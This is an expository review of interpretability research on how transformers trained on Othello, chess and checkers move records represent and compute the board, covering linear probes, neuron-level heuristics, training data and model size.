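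The objection is that the representation Li and colleagues had found to be nonlinear became linear only because the labels changed, while the model stayed the same. If researchers may change the labels whenever a linear probe fails, they can rescue the linear representation hypothesis from almost any result. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with an example from physics. Suppose a network that models gravity has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. You could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and since Newton's law uses the square, the second description may be the more natural one. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

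Relabelling the pieces as "mine" and "yours" deserves much more trust than an arbitrary relabelling would. The labels came from a neuron's behaviour, not from a search for labels that would raise the probe's score. They also follow from a symmetry of the game, and changing the activations along the new directions changes the model's moves as expected.

Many neurons besides Nanda's also fit the new labels. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, to predict each neuron's activity. The questions were about which squares were mine, yours or empty, which move came last and which discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, where Nanda found his neuron, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Singh and colleagues think the rest probably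 take part in computations that are more spread out or don't follow such rules.

The Othello result shows that a network can store a whole board as directions, but it doesn't show that networks store everything this way. Othello has a small, exact state that is extremely useful for predicting the next move, and Othello-GPT has plenty of room to store it. Two directions for each of 64 squares take up 128 of the 512 dimensions of the residual stream. Nanda calls this a major investment and warns that a language model, which has far more to keep track of, might use shortcuts that take up less capacity.

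### Splitting the directions into squares and colours

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, three for each square, and treats them as unrelated. But "e5 is mine" has something in common with "e5 is yours", and something else in common with "e6 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to make use of this. It learns one vector q for each square and one vector f for each of the three states, and combines them as follows:

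B = M(x)

score(square s, state c) = qₛᵀ B f꜀

Here x is the residual stream vector, and M is a linear map that turns its 512 numbers into a small table B. In the version Lee and colleagues study most closely, B has 52 rows and 2 columns, each square's vector has 52 numbers, and each state's vector has 2. To score e5 as "mine", the probe combines the vectors for e5 and "mine" and uses the result to compute one number from B. It uses the same "mine" vector for all 64 squares. The scores are still linear in x, so this is a linear probe restricted in which directions it can use.

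It reaches about 99% accuracy, like the ordinary linear probe, with far fewer parameters:

52 × 2 × 512 + 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 = 56,582

The ordinary probe has 192 × 512 = 98,304 parameters, so the factored probe is 42% smaller. Most of that reduction comes from removing redundancy in the ordinary probe, not from separating squares from colours. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so one of the three directions for each square is redundant, as Lee and colleagues point out in an appendix. A probe with two directions per square would have 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters and classify the board equally well. The factored probe is only about 14% smaller than that.

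To check whether any compression would work as well, Lee and colleagues also compressed the ordinary probe's matrix with a truncated singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix by a simpler one. At the size of the factored probe, accuracy fell to 85%, and it took about 50% more parameters to get back to 99%. This suggests that the split into squares and colours captures real structure, but the comparison favours the factored probe, which learned its weights under the size limit, whereas the ordinary one was cut down after training. When Cao and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same 20,000 games, the factored one scored 99.20% and the ordinary one 99.37%. The restrictions therefore lowered accuracy slightly, with about a quarter more squares wrong.

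The square vectors reflect the layout of the board. Othello-GPT receives each square as an arbitrary token, and the tokens don't indicate that e5 is next to e6. Yet when Lee and colleagues looked up the most similar vectors for each square, about 60% belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. Some of this comes from the game, since neighbouring squares tend to have related contents. To measure that part, Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same positions, and the variance explained dropped to 24%. With randomly filled boards, it was 3%.

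These percentages depend partly on how training happens to set up the probe. You can stretch or rotate the square vectors or the state vectors without changing any score, as long as you adjust M to compensate. Cao and colleagues found that the angle between two state vectors changed from 131° to 105° between training runs with no change in accuracy. The gap between 54% and the 24% baseline is therefore better evidence than either number alone. Lee and colleagues claim only that Othello-GPT's board directions can be factored into squares and colours, not that the model itself stores the two separately or multiplies them together.

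## How the board is computed, layer by layer

A person following an Othello game from its record updates the board move by move: place the new disc, turn over whatever it outflanks, go on to the next move. With Bₜ for the board after t moves and mₜ for the latest move, this is a loop:

Bₜ = F(Bₜ₋₁, mₜ)

An eight-layer transformer cannot run this loop for a whole game. Suppose the board for move 29 is in the residual stream at position 29 after layer 5. Position 30 can first read it through the attention heads of layer 6, so the board for move 30 is ready after layer 6 at the earliest. The board for move 31 is then ready after layer 7 and the board for move 32 after layer 8, so no layer is left to compute the board for move 33. Nanda and colleagues note that the loop would need 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game.

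Othello-GPT therefore has to compute the board at each position from the whole list of moves, in eight layers. An earlier position's finished board comes too late for later positions to use, but they can use its partial results, because each layer has access to what earlier positions had computed by the end of the previous layer.

Training only on the next move still produces this preparatory work, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why by splitting the training signal into three parts. The first comes from the very next prediction, and the second from later predictions, whose errors reach earlier positions through attention. The third arises because all positions share the same weights, so a computation learned at positions where it helps also runs at the others. For Othello squares that have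 no effect on the next legal moves, the first part's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two were positive. The model still represents these squares, but less accurately than the squares that matter for the next move, and the gap widens in deeper layers.

### Which squares are occupied

The easiest fact about a square such as c4 is whether anyone has played on it. Each token names the square just played, so the residual stream at that position holds this fact from the start, and attention only has to copy it to later positions. If Emb(m) is the vector for move m, and V and O are the two matrices with which a head reads and writes, the head adds a multiple of

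Emb(m) V O

to every later position that attends to m. This expression contains nothing but weights, so Nanda and colleagues could compute it without running any games. They compared it with the probe's direction for "this square is empty" and found an average cosine similarity of −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. A value of −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, and two random directions in 512 dimensions would nearly always score within 0.15 of zero. The heads of the first layer thus write something very close to "not empty". Across this one attention block, the accuracy of telling empty squares from full ones rises from 76.8% to 98.9%.

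Attention heads don't need to copy the latest move, because it is already at the current position. According to the working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the first MLP block has one neuron for each playable square that fires when a player has just moved there and pushes the residual stream towards "not empty". One attention head copies the previous move to the current position, and another copies the move before that. The note checks these two heads in detail and only conjectures that other heads do the same for older moves, but the weight comparison by Nanda and colleagues supports the conjecture.

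### Whose moves the heads read

Several first-layer heads read only every other move. Numbered from 1, heads 1, 3 and 8 read moves an odd number of steps back, which are those of the player now to move. Heads 4 and 7 read moves an even number of steps back, which are the opponent's. A head of either kind can report that "I" or "you" played on a square without any information about who is Black, which fits the relative encoding. (Nanda and colleagues group the heads in the same way but call the first group "your" moves, apparently because they take the player who has just moved as "me" here.)

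*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* sorts the heads of all eight layers by what they attend to:

| Layer | Moves of the player to move (%) | Moves of the opponent (%) | Only the first or a very recent move (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 25 | 0 | 38 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 87 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 38 | 0 | 13 |
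| 7 | 10 | 12 | 29 | 49 |
| 8 | 0 | 26 | 49 | 24 |

Heads in the early layers attend to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers attend mostly to the most recent ones. In the last two layers, more than a quarter of the heads attend only to the first move, possibly because they have little information left to gather. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) edited the board representation at various depths of another Othello model of the same size. They concluded, similarly, that the model gathers the move history in its early layers, compresses it into a board around layers 4 and 5, and then computes the legal moves without using the history again. If Othello-GPT works the same way, the board that probes read most accurately, after layer 7, comes too late to affect the prediction.

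### Which discs have flipped

Garg's predictor, which uses who played where and ignores flips, got about 81% of squares right. A linear probe gets 90.9% after the first layer of Othello-GPT, so the first MLP block must be estimating some of the flips.

Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for "this disc has just flipped". They trained linear probes to distinguish the discs flipped by the latest move from all other squares. The F1 score was 75 after the first layer, 92 after the third and 97 after the sixth (with layers read in the same way as for the board probes). The model uses this direction, too. When they subtracted it for one flipped disc, the model's top predictions largely matched the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

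A record of the flips at every position would help later positions, because a disc always shows the colour of the player who last placed or flipped it. To find the colour of c4, a head would only need the most recent move that affected c4. But the flips at that move depended on the colours at the time, which depended on earlier flips. The model has to stop tracing these dependencies at some point, and it seems to use a guess for the rest.

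### A rule that guesses

The working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one such guess, for c4 in a game where the sixth move is a4. The squares a4, b4, c4 and d4 lie in a line from the edge to the centre. After a4 is played, the disc on c4 belongs to the opponent of the player whose turn is next. A probe gives "mine" and "yours" about equal probability after the first layer, and gives the right answer after the second.

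The second layer's attention heads added 0.19 in the direction "c4 is mine", and its MLP block added −0.77. Neuron 421 alone accounted for about 37% of the change. It fires when someone has just played a4, and its output pushes b4, c4 and d4 together towards "yours". This may be because a disc played on the edge must outflank at least one other disc, which is likely to be on the line towards the centre.

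In 50 test games, the neuron stayed silent after a4 in the six games where b4 or c4 was still empty. (The centre square d4 is never empty.) The note explains how this works for b4. A neuron in the first layer fires if nobody has played b4 yet, and it suppresses neuron 421. It gets the information from heads 2, 5 and 6, the three first-layer heads that are not limited to one player's moves. The whole rule is:

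if a4 was just played, and b4 and c4 are occupied, then move b4, c4 and d4 towards "yours"

Cao and colleagues describe this neuron as part of a circuit for outflanking, which depends on the colours of the discs. But the neuron responds only to whether the squares are occupied, which is most of what the model has computed by then. It was therefore wrong in seven of the 44 games in which it fired, where at least one disc on b4 or c4 belonged to the player to move. Later layers corrected all seven errors. The probe's output settled on the right answer after the second layer in one game, after the fourth in four and after the fifth in two.

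This case is unusually well documented, but the path from a4 through this neuron accounts for only 20–25% of the change at c4 in that one game. Two other neurons that also push squares in this line towards "yours" supply another 30% of the MLP block's contribution, and the rest remains unexplained.

### The bag of heuristics

The conjecture in the note is that the model assembles its board from many rules of this kind. Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager made the same case more generally in 2024, in what became known as the bag-of-heuristics account. On this view, Othello-GPT has separate rules for separate places on the board, rather than a general procedure for flipping discs anywhere. Each rule is right most of the time, and their contributions add up to the correct board. Lin and her co-authors also found neurons in the later layers that respond to particular patterns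 that make a move legal.

Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically, using the decision trees described earlier. These trees check at most four conditions in sequence, and they predicted about 45% of the neurons in the sixth layer well. Simpler alternatives, such as a weighted sum of a few facts about the board, did worse, so the neurons do respond to combinations of facts, such as diagonal patterns like the one Nanda's neuron detects.

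To test whether the trees describe what the neurons contribute, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-predicted neurons with the outputs of their trees, layer by layer, except in the last. The model's predictions stayed accurate. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activity, sharply reduced performance, most of all in the sixth and seventh layers.

A second experiment was more specific. For each playable square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern. Then they compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other one did. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block:

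| Effect on the legal move | Legal through the targeted pattern | Legal through the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The effect is clearly specific to the pattern but incomplete. In about two thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the model must recognise the same pattern. The separation was weaker for the 12 playable squares around the centre. Singh and colleagues report a five- to tenfold stronger effect in their abstract. This fits the thresholds in the table better than it fits the average drop, which only doubled.

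These experiments are better evidence of how the model gets from the board to the legal moves than of how it computes the board. The trees receive the true board as input, and the neurons that fit them best are in the sixth and seventh layers, after the model has computed most of the board. Singh and colleagues describe the first five layers as building a distributed representation that their trees capture less well. They also cite 2025 work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not follow local rules. The evidence that a bag of heuristics computes the board itself is therefore much weaker, and consists largely of case studies like that of neuron 421.

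A list of local rules for legal moves can be exact rather than heuristic. Each way a move can outflank discs corresponds to a pair of squares, the square to play and another on the same line, with at least one square between them. The board has 1,036 such pairs, or 960 without those that start on a centre square. A complete list would have 960 patterns, and Othello-GPT's MLP blocks have 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 neurons in which to store them. A short program could check each line in a loop, but an MLP block cannot reuse one detector across the board, so it needs separate weights for each location. The absence of a compact algorithm at this stage may reflect the architecture more than any failure to learn the rule.

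### Many rules, one board

In Othello-GPT, a bag of heuristics is compatible with a world model because the rules can write to the same place. The two are often treated as rivals, as in Mitchell's discussion. Neuron 421, for example, adds to the directions for b4, c4 and d4 rather than predicting a move. Later rules correct its output by writing to the same directions, and the probe reads only the total.

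Rules that are unreliable individually can be accurate in combination. Neuron 421 was right about both b4 and c4 in 37 of the 44 games in which it fired (84%). If several rules with this accuracy voted on a square and made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right 97% of the time and a majority of nine 99%. Real rules will often fail on the same unusual positions, so adding more of them helps less. But a later rule can improve on simple voting because it can use the results of earlier layers.

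If the model kept several partial boards in different places, the probe might be reading only one of them. Singh and colleagues tested for this by removing the probe's directions from the activations after the sixth layer and training a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, compared with 99.4% before, and they conclude that the representation is unique. Always predicting "empty" would score higher than 33%, which is odd unless the score weights the three states equally. The result is good evidence against a second linear copy, which would have kept the accuracy high, but the test cannot detect a nonlinear one.

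*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) projects the directions of ordinary linear probes onto two dimensions and shows that they also have the board-like layout Lee and colleagues found in their square vectors. Rules that update a run of adjacent squares together, as neuron 421 does, might help produce this layout.

A model could represent the board well enough for a probe to reach 99% accuracy and still compute it with a collection of local rules rather than a general method. Unusual positions can help distinguish the two, because a general method should work equally well on every position, while a set of rules should fail where several of them are wrong at once.

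Much less is known about how chess models compute their boards. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm for a transformer similar to GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) trained on chess games in standard notation. Chess differs from Othello in ways that should affect the early layers. A model that reads single characters has to combine "N", "f" and "3" into a move before it can update the board, which may be why *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* found so little of the board after the first layer of a chess model. The model must also determine which knight could have reached f3 so that it can clear the square the knight left. But chess has no flips, so the chain of dependencies is usually much shorter than in Othello.

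### Legal moves before the board

If Othello-GPT always computed the board first and derived the legal moves from it, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this for every stage of the game. They looked for the first layer at which the probes classified all 64 squares correctly, and the first layer at which the top N predictions were exactly the N legal moves. To get predictions from each layer, they applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream after that layer.

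In the first half of the game, the board is usually complete at an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves are sometimes complete first, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Requiring a perfect board may partly explain this, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with two looser criteria. One required 90% of the squares, and the other required only a minimal set of squares that makes each legal move playable. The legal moves were still complete before the board in many late positions.

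The most likely explanation is that there are easier ways to find legal moves late in the game. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move. The list of empty squares is then the complete answer, and the model computes it by the end of its first attention block without working out the colour of any disc. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when nearly all empty squares are legal, the model might combine emptiness with simple facts about a square's surroundings, such as whether the square is on the edge.

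These shortcuts would also make an accurate late board less useful to the model, and probe accuracy does drop towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the model computes the late board poorly because it has another method, or learned another method because the late board is too hard to compute. Othello-GPT's move predictions also become less reliable. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, when only two squares are still empty.

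*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* suggests that the model may rely only on surface statistics late in the game, since editing its internal board had less effect there. But when Nanda and colleagues edited the board at positions after move 30, the predictions matched the edited board with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit, which suggests that the model still uses the board late in the game. The model apparently uses both methods, making a quick estimate from simple features in the early layers and correcting it from the board in later ones. Computing the board first and the moves second therefore describes the opening and early middle game well, but in the second half of the game, a correct list of legal moves is weak evidence that the model has already computed the board.

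## Chess, checkers and the effect of training games

Most of what researchers know about how a network builds its internal representation of the board comes from Othello-GPT trained on random games. When Li and colleagues trained a copy on championship games, its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game version. The best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong on the championship version, or about six per board, compared with 1.7%, or about one per board, on the random-game version.

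The championship model had still learned part of the board, since the same kind of probe gets more than 25% of squares wrong on an untrained network. But Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, calls the poor results on human games a major caveat, because most useful data does not come from random sampling. For example, nobody can produce computer code by choosing uniformly among the legal ways to continue a program.

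The two training sets differ in size and content, and either difference could explain the gap. The championship model trained on about 112,000 games (80% of a collection of 140,526), while the other trained on 20 million, nearly 180 times as many. Championship players try to win, so their games leave many legal moves unplayed. A model can predict such games well without learning that those moves are legal.

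### Sixteen million human chess games

Karvonen suspected that the championship set was too small, and tested this by training on far more human games. To get them, he switched to chess, which has billions of recorded games online. He downloaded 16 million from the site Lichess, 120 times as many as in the larger of the two championship collections.

His two models read each game one character at a time, in notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The smaller model is the same size as Othello-GPT. Both can read up to 1,023 characters, enough for about 92 turns. Each model trained on roughly 61 billion characters, going through its 6.5 billion characters of games about nine times.

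Karvonen trained separate 13-class probes for White's and Black's moves, using activations at the full stop before each White move and the space before each Black move. At these points, the last move is complete and the next has not begun. Within either set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes avoid the change of sides that made linear black-and-white probes fail in Othello.

Another test provides evidence that chess models also use a relative encoding. When Karvonen trained a single linear probe on every move with the labels white and black, it got only 86% of squares right, compared with 99.2% for the separate probes. A probe that identified every empty square and every kind of piece but guessed the colours would score about the same. It would be right on 52 of the 64 squares (81%) with 24 pieces on the board, and on 55 (86%) with 18 pieces.

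Other chess models fit this pattern less well. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer model on games in UCI notation. It recommended legal moves 99.9% of the time on unseen human games. Their linear probes used fixed labels for white and black pieces and still scored above 94% after layers 7 and 8. Balogh and Jelasity also used fixed colours and UCI notation, and their probes reached 97%. Probes could not score this high by guessing colours. Fixed labels may work because chess pieces never change colour, so a network can copy "white knight" from an earlier move without computing whose turn it is. That does not explain why Karvonen's model behaved differently, though the notation may matter.

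The separate probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly in Karvonen's 8-layer model, and 99.6% of the model's moves were legal. Training on human games can therefore produce both legal play and an accurate representation of the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* provides the fairest comparison with Othello. It scores the 8-layer chess model and the Othello model trained on random games in the same way, using activations after the sixth layer and excluding empty squares. Linear probes got an F1 score of 0.98 in chess and 0.99 in Othello.

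The chess model *chessLLM*, a character-level model with 94.4 million parameters, has a lower per-square accuracy of 85.6%, according to its model card. Always choosing the most common answer gives 64.5%.

### Too little data or the wrong kind

Karvonen's result shows that a network can learn the board from games played to win. It doesn't prove that 16 million championship games would have been enough for Othello-GPT to do the same, because he changed the game as well as the amount of data, and chess pieces are easier to track than Othello discs.

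More strategic games do not seem to make the board worse either. In his earlier account, Karvonen compared two 16-layer models, one trained on Lichess games and one on games by Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. Stockfish played White at full strength against versions of itself at various levels. Probes got 99.2% of squares right on the Stockfish-trained model and 98.6% on the Lichess-trained one. (The Lichess figure rose to 99.6% in his later paper.)

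Balogh and Jelasity's comparison is more controlled because they trained the same 86-million-parameter chess model on random, human and Stockfish games. These results are for ordinary next-token training, with each model tested on unseen games of the type it was trained on. The last column covers only squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts hold one.

| Training games | Legal moves (%) | Squares correct (%) | Piece squares correct (%) |
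|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3 | 84.2 | 60.1 |
| 500,000 human | 96.4 | 90.1 | 74.7 |
| 2 million random | 99.1 | 91.8 | 78.6 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.8 | 96.4 | 88.6 |
| 10 million random | 99.9 | 95.5 | 88.1 |
| 16 million human | 99.9 | 97.0 | 91.8 |

Models trained on 500,000 random games and on 500,000 human games play legal moves equally often, although the random games contain 29% more moves in total. This suggests that random games are not much better than human games for learning the rules. Increasing the number of random games from 500,000 to 10 million cuts the share of illegal moves from 3.7% to 0.1%, and the improvement with human games is similar.

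The higher probe scores for models trained on human games are weaker evidence that those models represent the board. Human players put their pieces on familiar squares, while random play scatters them, so a probe can predict more of the board in human games just from where pieces usually sit.

The experiment also doesn't separate the amount of data from the amount of training. Every model went through its games three times in batches of 512, so the model trained on 500,000 games had about 2,900 weight updates and the one trained on 10 million had about 59,000. Some of the improvement may come from the extra updates rather than the greater variety of games.

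There is still something to the idea that human games teach the rules less completely. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty as the number of equally likely options that would leave it just as uncertain. The model trained on 10 million random games has a perplexity of 5.76 per token, and the one trained on 16 million human games has 2.16. Nearly every move takes two tokens, so the figures per move are roughly

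5.76² ≈ 33 and 2.16² ≈ 4.7

Thirty-three is close to the number of legal moves in a typical middlegame position. A model has to find all of them to predict random games well, but to predict human games it mostly has to choose among about five plausible moves, and it gains little from learning whether a terrible move is legal. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about next-token training on strong games. A legal-move rate based on the model's top choice barely reflects this difference, because only that move has to be legal.

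The model trained on human games fails more often when it has to continue unfamiliar games. Balogh and Jelasity had it play against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. When the games started with moves from its training data, the model failed in 11% of them, either by making an illegal move or by wrongly predicting that the game was over. When they started with 60 random moves, it failed in 50%.

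Training on random games did not make a model better at playing legally against the same random opponent. Starting from moves in its own training data, the model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 9.3% of games, compared with 4.9% for the human-trained model. The random-trained model's games lasted about twice as long, so both models made roughly one illegal move for every 500 to 600 moves they played.

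Too little data is therefore the better explanation for the championship model's poor results, though the content of the games probably contributed. Training an Othello model on 112,000 random games, with the same number of updates, would test this. If that model represented the board as poorly as the championship model does, the strategic play in championship games would explain little of the poor results.

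### Checkers

The results in checkers seem to suggest the opposite. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained models as wide as Karvonen's on either 22,607 human games or 16 million random ones. The largest had 8 layers and 25 million parameters. Checkers notation numbers the 32 playable squares and uses a hyphen for an ordinary move ("11-15") and an "x" for a capture ("15x22"). The models read these records one character at a time, with a vocabulary of 17.

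The linear probes classified each playable square as mine, yours or empty, using the activations at the last character before a move. They did not distinguish ordinary pieces from kings, the pieces that have reached the far row, so even perfectly accurate probes would miss part of what determines the legal moves.

To measure legal play, Joshi and colleagues had each model write 100 games and counted the legal moves before the first invalid character. For the 8-layer models, they found:

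| Training games | Legal moves in 100 written games | Best probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 22,607 human | 4,808 | 86.6 |
| 16 million random | around 100 | 87.2 |
| None (untrained) | – | 75.7 |

The two trained models have almost equally readable boards, yet one writes complete legal games and the other manages about one legal move per game. Joshi and colleagues point out that their measure is strict, since one wrong character ends the count. That cannot account for a difference this large. If each move is legal with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of legal moves before the first failure is

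p / (1 − p)

If a model averages one legal move before its first illegal one, each move has about a one-half chance of being legal. With a 98% chance, the model would average about 30 legal moves before its first illegal one in a 48-move game.

The model's early failure is odd because the first moves of a game should be the easiest to learn. Joshi and colleagues report that training on random games was less stable, so the model may have trained badly. It may also have made notation mistakes, such as misplacing a space or move number, which would also count as broken rules. The result is therefore weak evidence that models don't learn the rules of checkers from random games.

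The human-trained model could have memorised long stretches of its training games and written legal games largely by reciting them. It trained on only 22,607 games for 600,000 steps, with 100 sequences of up to 399 characters per step, so it must have seen each game more than 2,000 times. Joshi and colleagues do not report how many of the games the model wrote were new, whereas Karvonen checked this for his chess models.

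Memorisation would explain how the model could write legal games with such an inaccurate representation of the board. The probe's accuracy of 86.6% means that it gets more than four of the 32 squares wrong on average. It makes only about 45% fewer errors than a probe on an untrained network, compared with 96% fewer for Karvonen's 8-layer chess model. In checkers, errors like these should often lead to illegal moves, because most official rules force a player to capture when possible. A misplaced piece anywhere on the board can create or hide a capture, and so change whether every other move is legal.

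The checkers results weaken the link between legal play and a decodable board, but mostly for models whose boards are inaccurate. A model can write legal games without an accurate board if it has memorised enough games. A probe can also recover much more of the board from a trained model than from an untrained one, even when the trained model's board is still too inaccurate to support legal play. The results do not show that a model with a nearly perfect board would play illegally.

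Per-square probe results are hard to find for models trained on the moves of other games, such as Go, shogi or Connect Four, and for recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each token. Walker and Lyons trained their recurrent networks on the boards themselves, so the networks' accuracy does not show that they could have learned the board from predicting moves alone.

### What human games add

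In random games, a model needs only the current position to predict the next move. The earlier moves also help in human games because they reveal something about the players, such as their skill. A beginner and a master who reach the same position will often continue differently.

Karvonen therefore looked for a representation of the players' skill. He first trained a linear probe to predict White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor probe could get fairly close by predicting a rating near the middle of that range.

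He then excluded players rated between 1550 and 2050 and trained probes to separate those below that range from those above it. Accuracy was 90.5% for the 16-layer model and 88.6% for the 8-layer one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% for untrained networks of the same sizes. Skill is clearly easier to read from the trained models, but the test only separates players at least 500 points apart, so it doesn't show that the models can distinguish a 1700 player from a 1900 player.

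The skill probes were most accurate at the last layer, while the board probes were most accurate at an earlier layer. Karvonen suggests the model works out the position and some candidate moves while it estimates skill and then uses the estimate to choose among the moves. The difference in layers fits this account but is only indirect evidence for it.

To test whether the model uses the estimate, Karvonen took the model's average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He added this skill vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish. He repeated the test from positions reached by 20 random moves. The table gives the model's win rates in percent, with draws counted as half a win.

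| Model and start of game | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The drops in the last column are large, but almost any disturbance might make a model play worse. Karvonen limited this problem by using only changes that left more than 98% of moves legal. The gains from normal starting positions are small and may come partly from his reporting the best of several settings. The most convincing result is that the 16-layer model's win rate after random openings rose to 2.6 times its original value, which random damage would be very unlikely to cause.

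The skill probe also suggests why the model plays so badly after random moves. It classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as games between weak players. The model is trained to continue a game as its players would, so it apparently responds to a random opening with weak moves, even when it could play better ones. Weaker play is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer represents the board accurately.

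The choice of training games seems to affect how much a model's win rate falls after random moves. In *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, HaileyStormC trained a 50-million-parameter transformer on Lichess games that were selected by rating and won by White. After 20 random moves, its win rate fell from 71.2% to 42.4%, a much smaller drop than in Karvonen's models. HaileyStormC attributes the smaller drop to the cleaner data, but the comparison is rough because the opponent was a different chess program. The win rate of a recurrent network of the same size, trained on the same games, fell from 74.9% to 45.6%.

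A model trained on human games also benefits from representing tactics. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports features in the 8-layer chess model that activate when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board, or when a player can answer a check by creating a pin (placing a piece where it cannot move without exposing the king). Karvonen and his co-authors looked for such features only in chess, since their Othello model was trained on random moves. Both features describe existing threats or available moves, so a model could compute them from the current board without look-ahead.

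## Accuracy against depth and parameter count

Probe accuracy depends so much on the training games that the effect of model size is clear only between models trained on the same ones. Few researchers have trained models of several sizes on the same games. Those who did mostly found that probes recover the board more accurately from larger models, but their results conflict on where in the model the board appears. These models are also small, and those probed for the board have between 3 and 50 million parameters.

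### Layer, depth, width and parameters

Researchers set a transformer's depth (the number of layers) and width (the length of the residual stream vector) before training. Together these give a parameter count of roughly 12 × depth × width². They choose which layer to probe after training.

A curve of accuracy over the layers of one model can differ from a curve over models of different depths, though the two are easy to confuse. The same layer may have a different function in each model. After layer 4 of a four-layer model, the residual stream has to contain a finished prediction, whereas in an eight-layer model it only has to contain something the remaining four layers can use.

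The models in the three probe series below all have a width of 512, so depth and parameter count rise together. These series can show that a 16-layer model represents the board more accurately than an 8-layer one, but not whether an 8-layer model of width 724, with the same 50 million parameters as the 16-layer model, would do equally well.

Width also affects the probe, because a wider model gives a linear probe more weights to fit. Probing untrained networks of several widths would show how much this matters. In Karvonen's tests, probes scored 75.0% on an untrained network with 8 layers and 74.7% on one with 16, so extra layers alone don't help the probe.

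Much recent work on Othello does not vary model size. Cao and colleagues, Chawla and colleagues, and Brodjian and colleagues all used models with 8 layers of width 512.

### The series side by side

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Dean Hazineh, Zechen Zhang and Jeffrey Chiu trained Othello models of different depths on more than 20 million random games. Karvonen varied the depth of chess models, and Joshi and colleagues varied the depth of checkers models. Walker and Lyons increased depth and width together in transformers that learned to output the chess position directly.

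The table lists each probed model's accuracy at its best layer and the equivalent average number of errors per board. It includes only the checkers models trained on human games. For Walker and Lyons, the accuracy is for human games held out for validation.

| Series | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Correct (%) | Errors per board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, linear probe (Hazineh and colleagues) | 1 | 512 | 3 | about 91 | about 6 |
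| | 4 | 512 | 13 | about 98 | about 1 |
| | 8 | 512 | 25 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| Chess, linear probe (Karvonen) | 8 | 512 | 25 | 99.1 | 0.58 |
| | 16 | 512 | 50 | 99.6 | 0.26 |
| Checkers, linear probe (Joshi and colleagues) | 1 | 512 | 3.2 | 72.6 | 8.8 |
| | 2 | 512 | 6.3 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| | 4 | 512 | 12.6 | 80.0 | 6.4 |
| | 8 | 512 | 25 | 86.6 | 4.3 |
| Chess, trained on the board (Walker and Lyons) | 1 | 128 | 3.1 | 95.9 | 3.1 |
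| | 2 | 256 | 7.8 | 99.5 | 0.40 |
| | 4 | 384 | 18.1 | 99.998 | 0.001 |
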